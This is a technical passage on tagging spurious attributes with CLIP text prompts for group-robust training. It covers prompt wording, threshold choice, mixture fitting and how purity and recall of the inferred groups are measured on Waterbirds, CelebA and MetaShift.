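When a value has several names, researchers usually average their text vectors and rescale the result to length one. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest synonyms and averaged five prompts for each background (such as "forest" and "mountain" for land, and "ocean" and "lake" for water). The worst-group accuracy of TIE* rose from 61.2% to 65.0% with ViT-B/32 and from 34.1% to 38.6% with ResNet-50, and stayed at about 61.5% with ViT-L/14. An and colleagues also found that changing the synonym can noticeably alter results, and that averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

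Averaging has a side effect when the two lists differ in length or variety. The average of several unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than one, and rescaling it raises its similarity to every image. If $m$ names all have cosine similarity $c$ to one another, the length of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}}$$

For five names with $c = 0.8$ this is 0.917. If an image has a similarity of 0.23 to each of five water names and to a single land name, rescaling raises its water score to $0.23/0.917 = 0.251$. At a temperature of 0.01, its water probability is then 0.89, even though it matched both sides equally well. Giving both values the same number of similarly varied names avoids most of this bias. Averaging the similarities themselves, without rescaling, avoids it entirely.

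### Mentioning the object

An image's score for a background prompt can depend on the bird. The word "water" is part of "waterbird", and the two also appear in captions of the same pictures. Setlur and colleagues' measurements show that CLIP at least partly separates the two, but even a small overlap does harm if it affects the wrong images.

Suppose the background shifts the margin by 0.03 toward the prompt that matches it, and the bird shifts it by 0.01 toward the prompt that resembles the bird. The margin in favor of water is then 0.04 for a waterbird on water and −0.04 for a landbird on land, but only 0.02 for a landbird on water and −0.02 for a waterbird on land. The last two groups, which are the rare ones, lie closer to the boundary, so a little noise in the scores mistags a larger share of them and lowers their recall.

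An and colleagues have a formula that might counter this. Instead of one prompt per background, they write one for every combination of class $y$ and attribute value $a$, and add up over the classes:

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{s_{y,a}/T}}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{y} e^{s_{y,a'}/T}}$$

where $s_{y,a}$ is the similarity of the image to a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird, on land". A photograph of a waterbird now finds a prompt with "waterbird" in it under both backgrounds. The hope is that the named bird accounts for the bird in the picture, so that "on water" has to match the scene.

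Naming the background in a label prompt causes the same difficulty. If each similarity were the sum of a class part and a background part, the class part would cancel and the overlap would remain. The same applies to the plain word "bird" in "Bird in front of water".

An and colleagues compared the sum over class names with prompts that use only the word "object", on the 13 image alterations described earlier. Average accuracy was 74.3% with class names and 73.8% without, but the differences on individual alterations were much larger. Class names helped on five alterations, hurt on seven and made no difference on one. They raised accuracy from 60% to 72% for elastic distortion and from 74% to 85% for grayscale, but lowered it from 89% to 75% for solarized images, in which bright tones are inverted. Because no alteration was associated with a particular class, these results provide little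 evidence about overlap with the label, and the case for class names on Waterbirds remains theoretical.

Tagging a training set can be simpler because each image's label is known, so only the prompts with the correct bird are needed. Waterbirds need only "a waterbird on water" and "a waterbird on land", and landbirds need only the corresponding landbird pair. An and colleagues could not do this because they were trying to predict the label. The two pairs may have different natural boundaries, so each class needs its own check.

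### Sentence templates

Radford and colleagues recommended full sentences such as "a photo of a …" over bare words, because CLIP learned from captions. Lu and colleagues' results mostly support this. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ViT-B/32, with true attribute values (TIE) and with CLIP's tags (TIE*).

| Template | True values | CLIP's tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
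| The name alone | 71.04% | 56.14% | 14.9 |
| "a photo with a … background" | 71.35% | 61.24% | 10.1 |
| "A photo with a spurious feature, …" | 69.63% | 67.60% | 2.0 |

Of their experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the tags. Both columns use the same text vectors for the shift and differ only in the source of the attribute values. The template hardly matters with the true values but changes the result by more than 11 points with CLIP's tags, so most of the effect probably comes from differences in tag quality. The phrase "a spurious feature" did best, although it seems unlikely to appear in a caption. For the ViT-L/14, with plain names, the same three templates differed by only about 3 points.

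Averaging over templates is safer than looking for the perfect one. Radford and colleagues published a set of 80 for ImageNet, ranging from "a bad photo of a …" to "a sculpture of a …". With a ViT-B/16, An and colleagues found that these raised class accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% with a single plain template to 68.3%. Some of the benefit of varied sentences doesn't come from their meaning. When An and colleagues replaced the descriptions in their own best prompts with random characters, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.6%, which was still higher than with the single template.

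Kim and colleagues build each sentence from a general ImageNet template ("a photo of a"), a template written for the dataset, and then the name. The dataset templates for Waterbirds include "bird on a", "bird and a" and "fowl on a". On CelebA they are just the name, or the name followed by "celebrity". Waterbirds has seven dataset templates, so the full set of 80 general ones would give 560 sentences per name. This still takes little compute, since CLIP encodes each sentence only once for the whole dataset. Some combinations are ungrammatical, but averaging over the sentences makes any single one unimportant.

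### Writing "not this attribute"

Many attributes are either present or absent, and absence is awkward to express in a prompt. Lu and colleagues used the prompts "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch" for ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which colored patches appear only beside benign lesions.

Negating a prompt with a plain "no" is risky. An and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats a prompt much like a bag of words, largely ignoring how the words relate. If the text vector were simply the sum of its word vectors, the two ISIC prompts would differ only by the vector for "no" minus the vector for "a", so the margin between them would contain nothing about patches. TIE* raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 42.2% to 61.1%, but this is weak evidence that the tags are accurate. When two prompts have nearly the same vector, TIE* subtracts nearly the same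 thing from every image, whatever its tag.

Kim and colleagues used an empty string for non-male faces, which avoids the word "no". CLIP scores each image against "a photo of a man celebrity" and "a photo of a celebrity", and the image is tagged male if the first prompt fits better. But the second prompt also fits every man, so the natural boundary may not lie at a margin of zero between the two scores.

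A third way is to name the opposite. An and colleagues paired "upside-down" with "upright" and "grayscale" with "colorful". This works best when people use the opposite word. They note that captions seldom mention an ordinary condition such as being upright, so CLIP has had little chance to learn the word from pictures. Gender doesn't have this problem, and "woman" is a more natural prompt than one that leaves gender out. The skin patches have no good opposite, but "a photo of a skin lesion" and "a photo of a skin lesion with a color patch" at least differ only in the patch.

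### How much a flawed prompt costs

Lu and colleagues also worked out how TIE compares with RoboShot, an earlier method by Adila and colleagues that uses no tags, when a background prompt partly describes the bird. RoboShot removes each image's own component along the attribute direction, whereas TIE subtracts the same average amount from all images with the same attribute value. If two pictures of water have components of 0.26 and 0.20, RoboShot sets both to zero. TIE subtracts the average, 0.23, leaving 0.03 and −0.03, which preserves the difference between the images.

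Lu and colleagues model an image as a vector with one coordinate for the background and one for the bird, each with mean +1 or −1, plus noise. The label prompt is the vector $(1, \beta)$ and the background prompt is $(1, \alpha)$. The background prompt responds only to the background when $\alpha = 0$, and responds more to the bird as $\alpha$ increases. They conclude that RoboShot has the higher worst-group accuracy only when $\alpha$ is close to zero.

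For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and the two kinds of bird are equally common. Worst-group accuracy is 50% without correction. With a perfect background prompt, RoboShot raises it to 84% and TIE to 76%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, RoboShot reaches only 67%, while TIE reaches 71%. RoboShot drops more because it removes everything along the prompt's direction, including any information about the bird that the prompt contains.

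On Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues paired six names for land with six for water, giving 36 pairs of prompts. They then averaged two names on each side, giving 225 combinations. TIE did clearly better than RoboShot across them. But TIE is given the true attribute values, while TIE* uses the prompts for both the tags and the shift, so a flawed prompt affects both. TIE* still beat RoboShot in the main experiment, by 61.2% to 54.4% with ViT-B/32, but it was more sensitive to the template. Switching between the bare name and the "spurious feature" template changed RoboShot's result by less than 2 points and TIE*'s by more than 11.

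### Comparing several sets of prompts

No single wording stands out in these results, so it makes sense to write three or four sets of prompts and compare their tags. The sets should differ in more than the template. For Waterbirds, one set might be "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest". Another could compare the average for "ocean" and "lake" with the average for "forest" and "bamboo", which avoids the words in the class names. A third could use the known label, as described above.

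One way to compare prompt sets is to tag the training set with each and count the images on which each pair disagrees. If the attribute has two values, exactly one set in the pair is right about each of those images. For example, if sets A and B disagree on 144 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (3.0%), at least one of them makes 72 or more errors, which is more than the number of waterbirds on land in the whole training set.

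The disagreement rate should be calculated separately for each class, because the overall rate mostly reflects the landbirds. If 60 of the 144 images on which the sets disagree are waterbirds, the rate is 5.4% for waterbirds and 2.3% for landbirds.

Someone then labels the background of each of the 144 images by hand. If A is right on 100 and B on 44, A makes exactly 56 fewer errors than B over the entire training set, because the two give the same tag on every other image. This comparison takes 144 human labels instead of 4,795. Images with both land and water, or neither, are best counted separately.

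The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose A contains the word "water" and B does not, and A's errors are mainly waterbirds on land tagged as water and landbirds on water tagged as land. A's tags then probably depend on the bird rather than the background, and rewording A is more useful than adding templates.

Agreement between the prompt sets is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the sets go through the same two encoders. If the bird affects every prompt's score in the same way, the sets will agree on the wrong tag. The person checking should therefore also look at the images on which all sets agree, taking a random sample from each pseudo group. A random sample of the whole training set would include few, if any, images from a group of 56.

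## Setting the threshold between attribute values

The prompts give every image a margin, and the tagger still needs a rule that turns the margin into a tag. Jiang and colleagues, like most people who tag with CLIP, simply take the prompt closest to the image. With one prompt for land and one for water, that amounts to a threshold of zero on the margin

$$m = s_{\text{land}} - s_{\text{water}}$$

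The tag is land if $m$ is above zero and water if it is below.

A cut-off on the tag probability is a threshold on the margin too. The probability of land exceeds $t$ when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}} > t, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad m > T\,\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At $T = 0.01$, a probability cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of zero, 0.9 to 0.022 and 0.99 to 0.046. These margins scale with the temperature. Jiang and colleagues give their temperature as 30 and write it as a divisor, but dividing cosines by 30 would leave every two-way probability within 0.02 of one half. They presumably multiply by 30, which makes $T$ about 0.033, so a probability of 0.9 requires a margin of 0.073. Setting the threshold on the margin avoids this ambiguity.

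### Why zero can be wrong

One of the two prompts may fit every image slightly better regardless of background, perhaps because its wording is closer to the usual captions for such photographs. If this adds 0.01 to the land prompt's score on every image, all the margins rise by 0.01, and so does the best threshold.

The attribute's frequency also matters, and it differs by class. In the Waterbirds training set, only 5% of waterbirds are on land, compared with 95% of landbirds. Suppose an image's margin is halfway between those of a typical land background and a typical water background. The background is probably water if the bird is a waterbird, because most waterbirds are on water, and probably land if it is a landbird.

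An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Of the 1,113 training waterbirds, 1,057 are on water and 56 are on land. In the example, the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean of −0.02 on water and +0.02 on land. The table shows which images are assigned to the group "waterbird on land" at different thresholds.

| Threshold | True members found (of 56) | Intruders from water | Purity | Recall |
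|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 56 | 168 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 55 | 24 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 52 | 7 | 89% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 47 | 1 | 97% | 84% |
| 0.022 | 24 | 0 | nearly 100% | 42% |

A threshold of zero lies two standard deviations from both means, so it mistags 2.3% of each group. That is one image from the group of 56 and 24 from the group of 1,057, so nearly a third of the images tagged as the smaller group don't belong there. Moving the threshold to 0.01 removes almost all of these mistagged images, along with eight true members. A cautious-sounding probability cut-off of 0.9 removes more than half of the true members.

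The first row also shows how choosing the closest prompt would perform if the land prompt's score were 0.01 higher. Raising it by 0.014 would lower the tagging accuracy on waterbirds on water from 98% to 72%, the same as the worst-group figure that Jiang and colleagues measured for a ViT-L/14. There is no evidence that such an offset caused their result, but a poor score at a threshold of zero can come from either a badly placed threshold or a model that can't detect the background.

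### Purity or recall

A waterbird on land that the tagger misses is grouped with the waterbirds on water, so reweighting gives it a small weight. A waterbird on water wrongly tagged as on land gets a large weight it doesn't need, and it also makes the land group look easier than it is. If the average loss is 0.70 on true waterbirds on land and 0.10 on waterbirds on water, the group tagged as waterbirds on land at threshold zero has an average loss of about 0.52, so group DRO gives it less weight than it should.

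Nam and colleagues trained SSA's attribute predictor on CelebA in two ways, using a tenth of the validation set as labelled examples. The first predictor correctly identified 76.4% of blond men and 98.8% of blond women, while the second identified 83.6% and 95.1%. If those rates hold for the whole training set, which has 16 times as many blond women as blond men, the purity of the "blond man" group would be about 79% with the first predictor and about 51% with the second. Group DRO with the second predictor's tags still reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0%, slightly above the 88.5% that Nam and colleagues got with true groups.

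A group with a purity of about half can therefore be good enough. In the clustering experiment with BiT features described earlier, a purity of 93% and a recall of 68% led to 87.3%. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison only weakly supports favoring recall. The evidence also comes from a group of 1,387 images, and a group of 56 may behave differently.

### Comparing taggers at every threshold

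A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well the margins separate two groups without fixing a threshold. For each possible threshold, it plots the recall of one group against the share of the other group that the tagger wrongly assigns to the first. In the example, a threshold of zero gives the point (2.3%, 97.7%), and 0.01 gives (0.1%, 84.1%). The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random waterbird on land has a higher margin than a random waterbird on water. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

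For two normal distributions with the same spread, the area is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{land}}-\mu_{\text{water}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The example gives $\Phi(2.83) = 0.998$, which looks almost perfect, although the purity at threshold zero is only 69%. AUROC takes no account of how many images each group has. Nor does it change if one prompt has a head start, since adding the same amount to every margin leaves their order alone. It is good for choosing between models or prompts and tells one nothing about where to put the threshold.

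Kim and colleagues used ROC curves to compare tags from their Bias-to-Text keywords with three other methods on blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For JTT, they used the ERM classifier's confidence as the score. Domino fits a mixture of clusters to CLIP's image vectors, taking into account the labels and the classifier's predictions. Kim and colleagues set it to find two clusters per class. Failure Direction trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate images the original classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The keyword tags performed far better than the other methods in all three groups, with curves close to the ideal.

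The keyword prompts have an advantage in this comparison because they name the attribute that defines the groups, whereas the three other methods look for images on which the classifier fails. This is a reason to name the attribute when possible. Jiang and colleagues found similar results at a fixed threshold with CLIP ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, treating an ERM model's mistakes as the rare attribute value gave a worst-group tagging accuracy of 16.1%, and clustering gave 17.9%. On CelebA, the figures were 16.5% and 62.4%, compared with 97.1% for the closest prompt.

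### Choosing with labelled images

The direct way to set a threshold is to label some images by hand and count the errors at each candidate value. A random sample of 100 waterbirds would include only about five on land, so most of the labeling effort would be wasted. Sorting the waterbirds by margin and labeling from the top down works better. In the example, the top 126 images include nearly all 56 waterbirds on land.

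A few labelled images may be enough to set the threshold. Nam and colleagues used a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set and trained SSA's whole attribute predictor on 58 labelled images, six of them from the smallest group. The final classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on its worst group. Since a threshold is a single number, setting it should take no more labels than training that predictor did.

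However, a threshold chosen on an existing validation set can be wrong for the training set if their group proportions differ. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of each kind of bird is on each background. In the example, the threshold with the fewest errors there would be zero, because the two groups are equally large and equally spread. In the training set, it is 0.0073. A balanced sample gives fair estimates of the error rate in each group, but choosing a threshold for the training set requires weighting those rates by its group sizes.

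Each class needs its own threshold for the same reason. Suppose the landbirds' margins follow the same two normal distributions. Few landbirds are on water, so the threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.0074. The threshold of 0.01 that worked well for waterbirds would tag about 555 landbirds on land as "water", three times the 184 that are on water.

SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each pseudo group, but only while it trains the attribute predictor. The predictor learns partly from its own confident tags, and common groups reach high confidence sooner, so a single threshold would let them dominate. Nam and colleagues therefore fix the threshold for the smallest group at 0.95 and adjust the others until each pseudo group supplies about the same number of images. In one CelebA run, this cut the number of tagged non-blond women used for training from 45,897 to 501, while the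 number of blond men went from 712 to 716. The separate thresholds raised recall for blond men from 76.4% to 83.6%. Once the predictor is trained, SSA drops the thresholds and gives every training image its more likely attribute value.

### Fitting a mixture to the scores

The shape of the scores can suggest a threshold without any labels. If land and water backgrounds produce two humps in the histogram, the threshold belongs somewhere between them. A two-component Gaussian mixture formalizes this by describing the margins as the sum of two normal distributions:

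$$f(m) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(m;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(m;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of images on land, and the fitting procedure estimates all five parameters from the margins. An image gets the value of whichever component more probably produced it. When both components have the same spread $\sigma$, the boundary is

$$m^* = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_2}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

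The first term of the threshold corrects for any tendency of one prompt to score higher than the other, and the second adjusts for how common each attribute value is. For the waterbirds in the example, the threshold is $0 + 0.0025 \times \ln(1057/56) = 0.0073$. It finds 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land and wrongly includes about three on water, so about 94% of the waterbirds tagged as on land are tagged correctly.

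Concept DRO, from *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), labels images this way but describes the attribute with pictures instead of text. For Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 50 pictures of bamboo and broadleaf trees and 50 of oceans and lakes. They passed these through an ordinarily trained bird classifier, took the features from its second-to-last layer, and trained a linear model to separate the two sets. The linear model's weights define a direction from water to land. Each training image's score is the cosine similarity between its features and that direction, and images in the mixture component with the higher mean are tagged "land". When an attribute has more than two values, they repeat the procedure for each value and give any untagged image a random tag.

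Group DRO with these tags reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. Averaged over groups, the Waterbirds tags had 76.3% purity and 83.9% recall. Yang and colleagues report 88.6% purity and 86.4% recall for the balanced validation set. The first pair of figures probably describes the training set. If so, recall was similar on both sets, but purity was 12 points lower on the training set, as expected when error rates are similar but group sizes are very unequal.

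The method depends heavily on the generated pictures. When the prompts were just "a photo of" a land or water background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 53.1%, below the 62.6% of ordinary training. The CelebA result was less sensitive, falling to 75.6% with pictures of a generic "male person" and "female person".

A mixture needs only one number per image, so it works equally well on margins from text prompts. Concept DRO fits it to all the training images together, but fitting each class separately seems better in the example. Across both classes 74% of the backgrounds are land, so the pooled boundary is about −0.0026. For waterbirds this boundary is worse than a threshold of zero, with 44 intruders and a purity of 56%.

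Fitting by class can also fail when one group is small. If a group makes up 5% of the class, the second component may capture a difference other than the intended attribute, such as oceans versus lakes. The simplest protection is to look at a few images on either side of the boundary.

### Leaving uncertain images untagged

A tagger can use two thresholds instead of one and leave images that score between them untagged. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021) gives such images random attribute values, so that methods that need a group for every image can still run. *GroupCoOp* (Kim, Oh and Kwak, 2025), which trains a separate text prompt for each group, adopts this idea. Its tagger is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, trained on one part of a group-labelled validation set, so it isn't zero-shot. GroupCoOp uses the other part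 to choose the confidence cut-off $\tau$.

The chosen $\tau$ maximizes the number of images that are either above it with a correct tag or below it with a wrong one. Raising $\tau$ past an image therefore adds one to this count if the tag is wrong and subtracts one if it is right. With two attribute values, a well-calibrated classifier is right at least half the time even when it is least confident, so on average raising $\tau$ does not increase the count. The rule sets many images aside only if the classifier does worse than guessing at low confidence, or if the validation sample is small enough for chance to affect the choice of $\tau$.

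Jung and colleagues draw random attribute values in proportion to their frequency in the class, and prove that this is equivalent to ignoring the images that receive them when measuring the accuracy gap between groups. The proof doesn't apply to reweighting or group DRO, which give extra weight to any image assigned to a small group. *GroupCoOp* draws each value with equal probability, because frequencies in the validation set may not match those in the training set. In the waterbird example, 175 images have margins within 0.01 of zero (a tag probability below 0.73), and only nine of them are on land. The table compares four ways of handling these images.

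| Treatment of the 175 uncertain images | True members in "waterbird on land" | Intruders | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest prompt | 55 | 24 | 69% |
| Left out | 47 | 1 | 97% |
| Random, 5% to land | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| Random, half to land | 52 | 85 | 38% |

An even split gives by far the lowest purity. Yet *GroupCoOp* reached worst-group accuracies of 84.9% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA with its tags, compared with 86.1% and 90.4% with true groups. Perhaps few images fell below the cut-off, and training may also tolerate some randomness. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that its worst-group accuracy stayed high when fewer than 10% of training images had random group labels. Randomizing the labels of 10% of the waterbirds with even odds would move about 53 of those on water into the group of 56 on land.

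Discarding examples below a confidence threshold does not remove every tagging error. In Nam and colleagues' CelebA run with a single fixed threshold, the unlabelled training portion contained 15,240 blond women and 906 blond men. The predictor confidently tagged 15,344 blond people as women, so at least 104 of them were men. Only 90 blond people fell below the threshold, and discarding them would not have removed these confident errors.

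Discarding uncertain images does the most harm when they come mainly from the rare group, as they do when the bird affects the margin. In the earlier example, the margin averages 0.04 in favor of water for waterbirds on water, but only 0.02 in favor of land for waterbirds on land. With the same standard deviation of 0.01, a probability cut-off of 0.9 discards 38 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water (4%) and 32 of the 56 on land (58%). The remaining 24 would each need more than twice the weight to give the group the same influence, which makes them easier to memorize. They also have the most obvious land backgrounds, so the group loses its harder cases. Using the tag probabilities as weights keeps these images, as does labelling the 70 uncertain waterbirds by hand.

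## Measuring how accurate the tags are

Papers usually report worst-group tag accuracy, the share of correct tags in the group where the tagger is least accurate. For CLIP, published values range from 68.1% to 97.1%. The table includes MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. A dash means that the papers do not list the prompt.

| Attribute | Source | CLIP model | Prompts | Worst-group tag accuracy |
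|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | "Bird in front of water", "Bird in front of a forest" | 90.55% |
| | Ghosal and Li | not named | names of the backgrounds | 83.9% |
| | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | "a photo of a bird on water", "a photo of a bird in a forest" | 72.0% |
| | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | the same | 68.1% |
| CelebA, gender | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | 97.1% |
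| | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 95.8% |
| | Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | 95.01% |
| MetaShift, indoors or outdoors | Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | 85.3% |
| | Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 84.9% |

The gap of almost 19 points between the two Waterbirds figures for a ViT-L/14 may have causes other than the prompts, and neither paper separates their effects. Jiang and colleagues cropped each image to its center, which can cut away background. Setlur and colleagues cite both OpenAI's CLIP and a later family trained on other data, so the two papers may have used different weights. The model's worst-group accuracy at naming the *bird* also differs by 16 points between the papers (59.4% and 43.2%).

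They probably used different images as well. The 90.55% figure matches 2,042 of 2,255 images, the size of each landbird group in the test set, and matches no whole number of images in any other Waterbirds group that *Mind the GAP* lists. Jiang and colleagues seem to have used the training set, because their Waterbirds figures for rival methods all match whole numbers of images out of 56, the number of training waterbirds on land. Their 72.0% and 68.1% for CLIP don't match whole numbers out of 56 or 184, the sizes of the two smallest training groups. If those figures also come from the training set, CLIP's worst group there was one of the two larger groups.

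Only Jiang and colleagues' comparison of their two encoders changes one thing at a time. The larger encoder scored 3.9 points higher on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 0.4 on MetaShift.

The 95.01% that Setlur and colleagues report for CelebA is probably CLIP's accuracy on gender, although their reversed description of the task, taken literally, would make it the accuracy on hair color. Their results table suggests that the description is a slip. It lists a worst-group accuracy of 84.60% and an average of 90.40% on CelebA for an earlier method, contrastive adapters. Jiang and colleagues list the same figures for that method on a task they define as recognizing blond hair.

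Gender is also an easy attribute to tag. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) cites earlier work in which CLIP's accuracy on various CelebA attributes ranged from 53% to 97%. It also found that CLIP identified gender more accurately when a face closely resembled an image in the public LAION-400M dataset.

### Errors in each group

Ghosal and Li give CLIP's accuracy for all four Waterbirds groups. Two of their figures, 83.9% and 88.6%, match 47 of 56 images and 163 of 184. Those totals are the sizes of two training groups, so the figures probably describe the training set. The last three columns below come from applying the four accuracies to the training counts. A group's tag accuracy is the same as its recall.

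| Group | Training images | Tag accuracy | True members tagged into it | Intruders | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.3% | 3,404 | 21 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 88.6% | 163 | 94 | 63% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 83.9% | 47 | 18 | 72% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 98.3% | 1,039 | 9 | 99% |

CLIP recognized a land background 97.3% of the time behind a landbird but only 83.9% of the time behind a waterbird. It also recognized water backgrounds more often behind waterbirds than behind landbirds. CLIP mistagged nine of the 56 waterbirds on land, whereas it would have mistagged only one or two at the error rate for landbirds on land.

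Ghosal and Li blame ambiguous scenes that simple prompts cannot capture. But ambiguity alone should affect both kinds of bird about equally, since their backgrounds come from the same types of scene. More likely, the bird affects the tag, perhaps mostly when the scene is unclear.

Average accuracy hides errors in the rare groups. CLIP's tags are right on 97.0% of the training images. A tagger that used only the bird type, tagging every waterbird "water" and every landbird "land", would be right on 95.0% of them but wrong on every image in both rare groups.

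Counting how often each tag occurs is no better as a check. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models, validates its pseudo-labels partly by comparing their frequencies with those of the true labels. CLIP would pass this test on Waterbirds, where it tags 27.2% of the training images as water and the true share is 25.9%. Yet more than a third of the images tagged "landbird on water" are actually on land. The overall frequencies still match closely because the errors in the two directions largely cancel.

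### From accuracy to purity

The purity of a rare group depends on two accuracies and two counts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{r\,n_{\text{rare}}}{r\,n_{\text{rare}} + (1-s)\,n_{\text{common}}}$$

Here $r$ is the tag accuracy in the rare group, $s$ is the tag accuracy in the common group of the same class, and the $n$'s are the true group sizes. Waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by 19 to 1, so $s$ matters far more than $r$. To produce a "waterbird on land" group with 90% recall and 90% purity, the tagger would have to tag about 99.5% of the waterbirds on water correctly.

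Worst-group accuracy sets only a minimum for purity. Jiang and colleagues' worst-group accuracy of 97.1% on CelebA means that every group's accuracy is at least that high. If both blond groups were at exactly 97.1%, CLIP would tag 1,347 blond men and 664 blond women as men, for a purity of 67% among images tagged as blond men.

On Waterbirds, the effect of a given worst-group tagging accuracy depends on which group is the worst. Suppose Setlur and colleagues' 90.55% also held on the training set. If landbirds on land were the worst group, the tagger would label about 331 of them "landbird on water", and at most 36% of the images with that label would be correct. If landbirds on water were the worst group, the tagger would miss only 17 of the 184.

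By the same reasoning, if Jiang and colleagues' 72.0% describes a common training group, one of the two rare groups has a purity of at most 16%. Yet their classifier did nearly as well with these tags as with true groups. Either training works even with very impure groups, or the 72.0% describes something else.

### Tags from clusters and from mistakes

Jiang and colleagues also ran their comparison with clustering and ERM mistakes using a ResNet-50, and on the MetaShift dataset. For clustering, they used k-means with one cluster for each attribute value. The table gives worst-group tag accuracy, with the ViT-L/14 result first and the ResNet-50 result second.

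| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 17.9%, 57.1% | 62.4%, 95.5% | 13.3%, 16.8% |
| ERM mistakes | 16.1%, 5.4% | 16.5%, 12.9% | 40.3%, 37.2% |
| Text prompts | 72.0%, 68.1% | 97.1%, 95.8% | 85.3%, 84.9% |

Random tags would be right about half the time in every group, so most of the results in the first two rows are worse than guessing. K-means probably does poorly because its clusters separate the images by something other than the attribute, such as the class. Its one good result, 95.5% on CelebA, fell to 62.4% with the other encoder. Without attribute labels, nobody could have known in advance which encoder would work.

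Tagging by ERM mistakes misses any waterbird on land that the classifier gets right, leaving it grouped with the waterbirds on water. The ViT-L/14 model flagged only nine of the 56 waterbirds on land. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) found another problem on CelebA, where the groups from JTT and from EIIL, another method that infers groups from a trained model, mainly followed blond hair, which is the class itself. Groups from the paper's own method, SPARE, mainly followed gender. The paper compared the groups with each annotated attribute using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1.

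Group inference without text can be more careful than this. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compare the training set with a second set whose groups have different proportions. Their method, GIC, trains an attribute classifier with output $\hat a$ to maximize

$$I(y;\hat a) + \gamma\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

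The first term, the mutual information, rewards an output that predicts the label $y$ in the training set. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards an output whose relation to the label changes between the training and validation sets. On Waterbirds, 85% of the birds on water in the training set are waterbirds, compared with 22% in the validation set, so an output that follows the background scores well on the second term. An output that follows the bird scores close to zero on that term, because the bird determines the label in both sets.

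Han and Zou report that GIC achieves higher purity and recall than earlier inference methods. It doesn't need the attribute to be named, but it needs a comparison set with different group proportions, and someone still has to find out what the inferred groups have in common.

### Taggers trained on labelled images

Ghosal and Li compared CLIP with SSA's semi-supervised predictor (Nam and colleagues) and with a supervised tagger trained only on the group-labelled validation images. For labelled data, these two taggers used either the full validation set of 1,199 images or 5% of it, about 60. The recall figures below are Ghosal and Li's, and the purities are calculated from the training counts.

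| Tagger | Labelled images | Waterbird on land: recall | Purity | Landbird on water: recall | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1,199 | 92.8% | 63% | 96.7% | 51% |
| Supervised | about 60 | 96.4% | 35% | 94.1% | 32% |
| Semi-supervised | 1,199 | 92.8% | 58% | 96.2% | 49% |
| Semi-supervised | about 60 | 91.1% | 42% | 95.1% | 23% |
| CLIP | none | 83.9% | 72% | 88.6% | 63% |

Ghosal and Li conclude that CLIP does relatively poorly on waterbirds on land, the smallest group. CLIP does have the lowest recall of the five taggers in both rare groups, but it also has the highest purity in both. It makes the fewest errors overall, about 142, compared with 212 for the best trained tagger.

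The balanced validation set probably explains the difference, since it has no correlation between bird type and background for a tagger to learn. CLIP seems to favor the usual background for each bird, so it misses some members of the rare groups but wrongly adds few other images to them. A different threshold could give any of these taggers higher purity or higher recall, so the table does not show which one separates the backgrounds best. On CelebA, Ghosal and Li found that CLIP was about as accurate as the semi-supervised tagger in each group.

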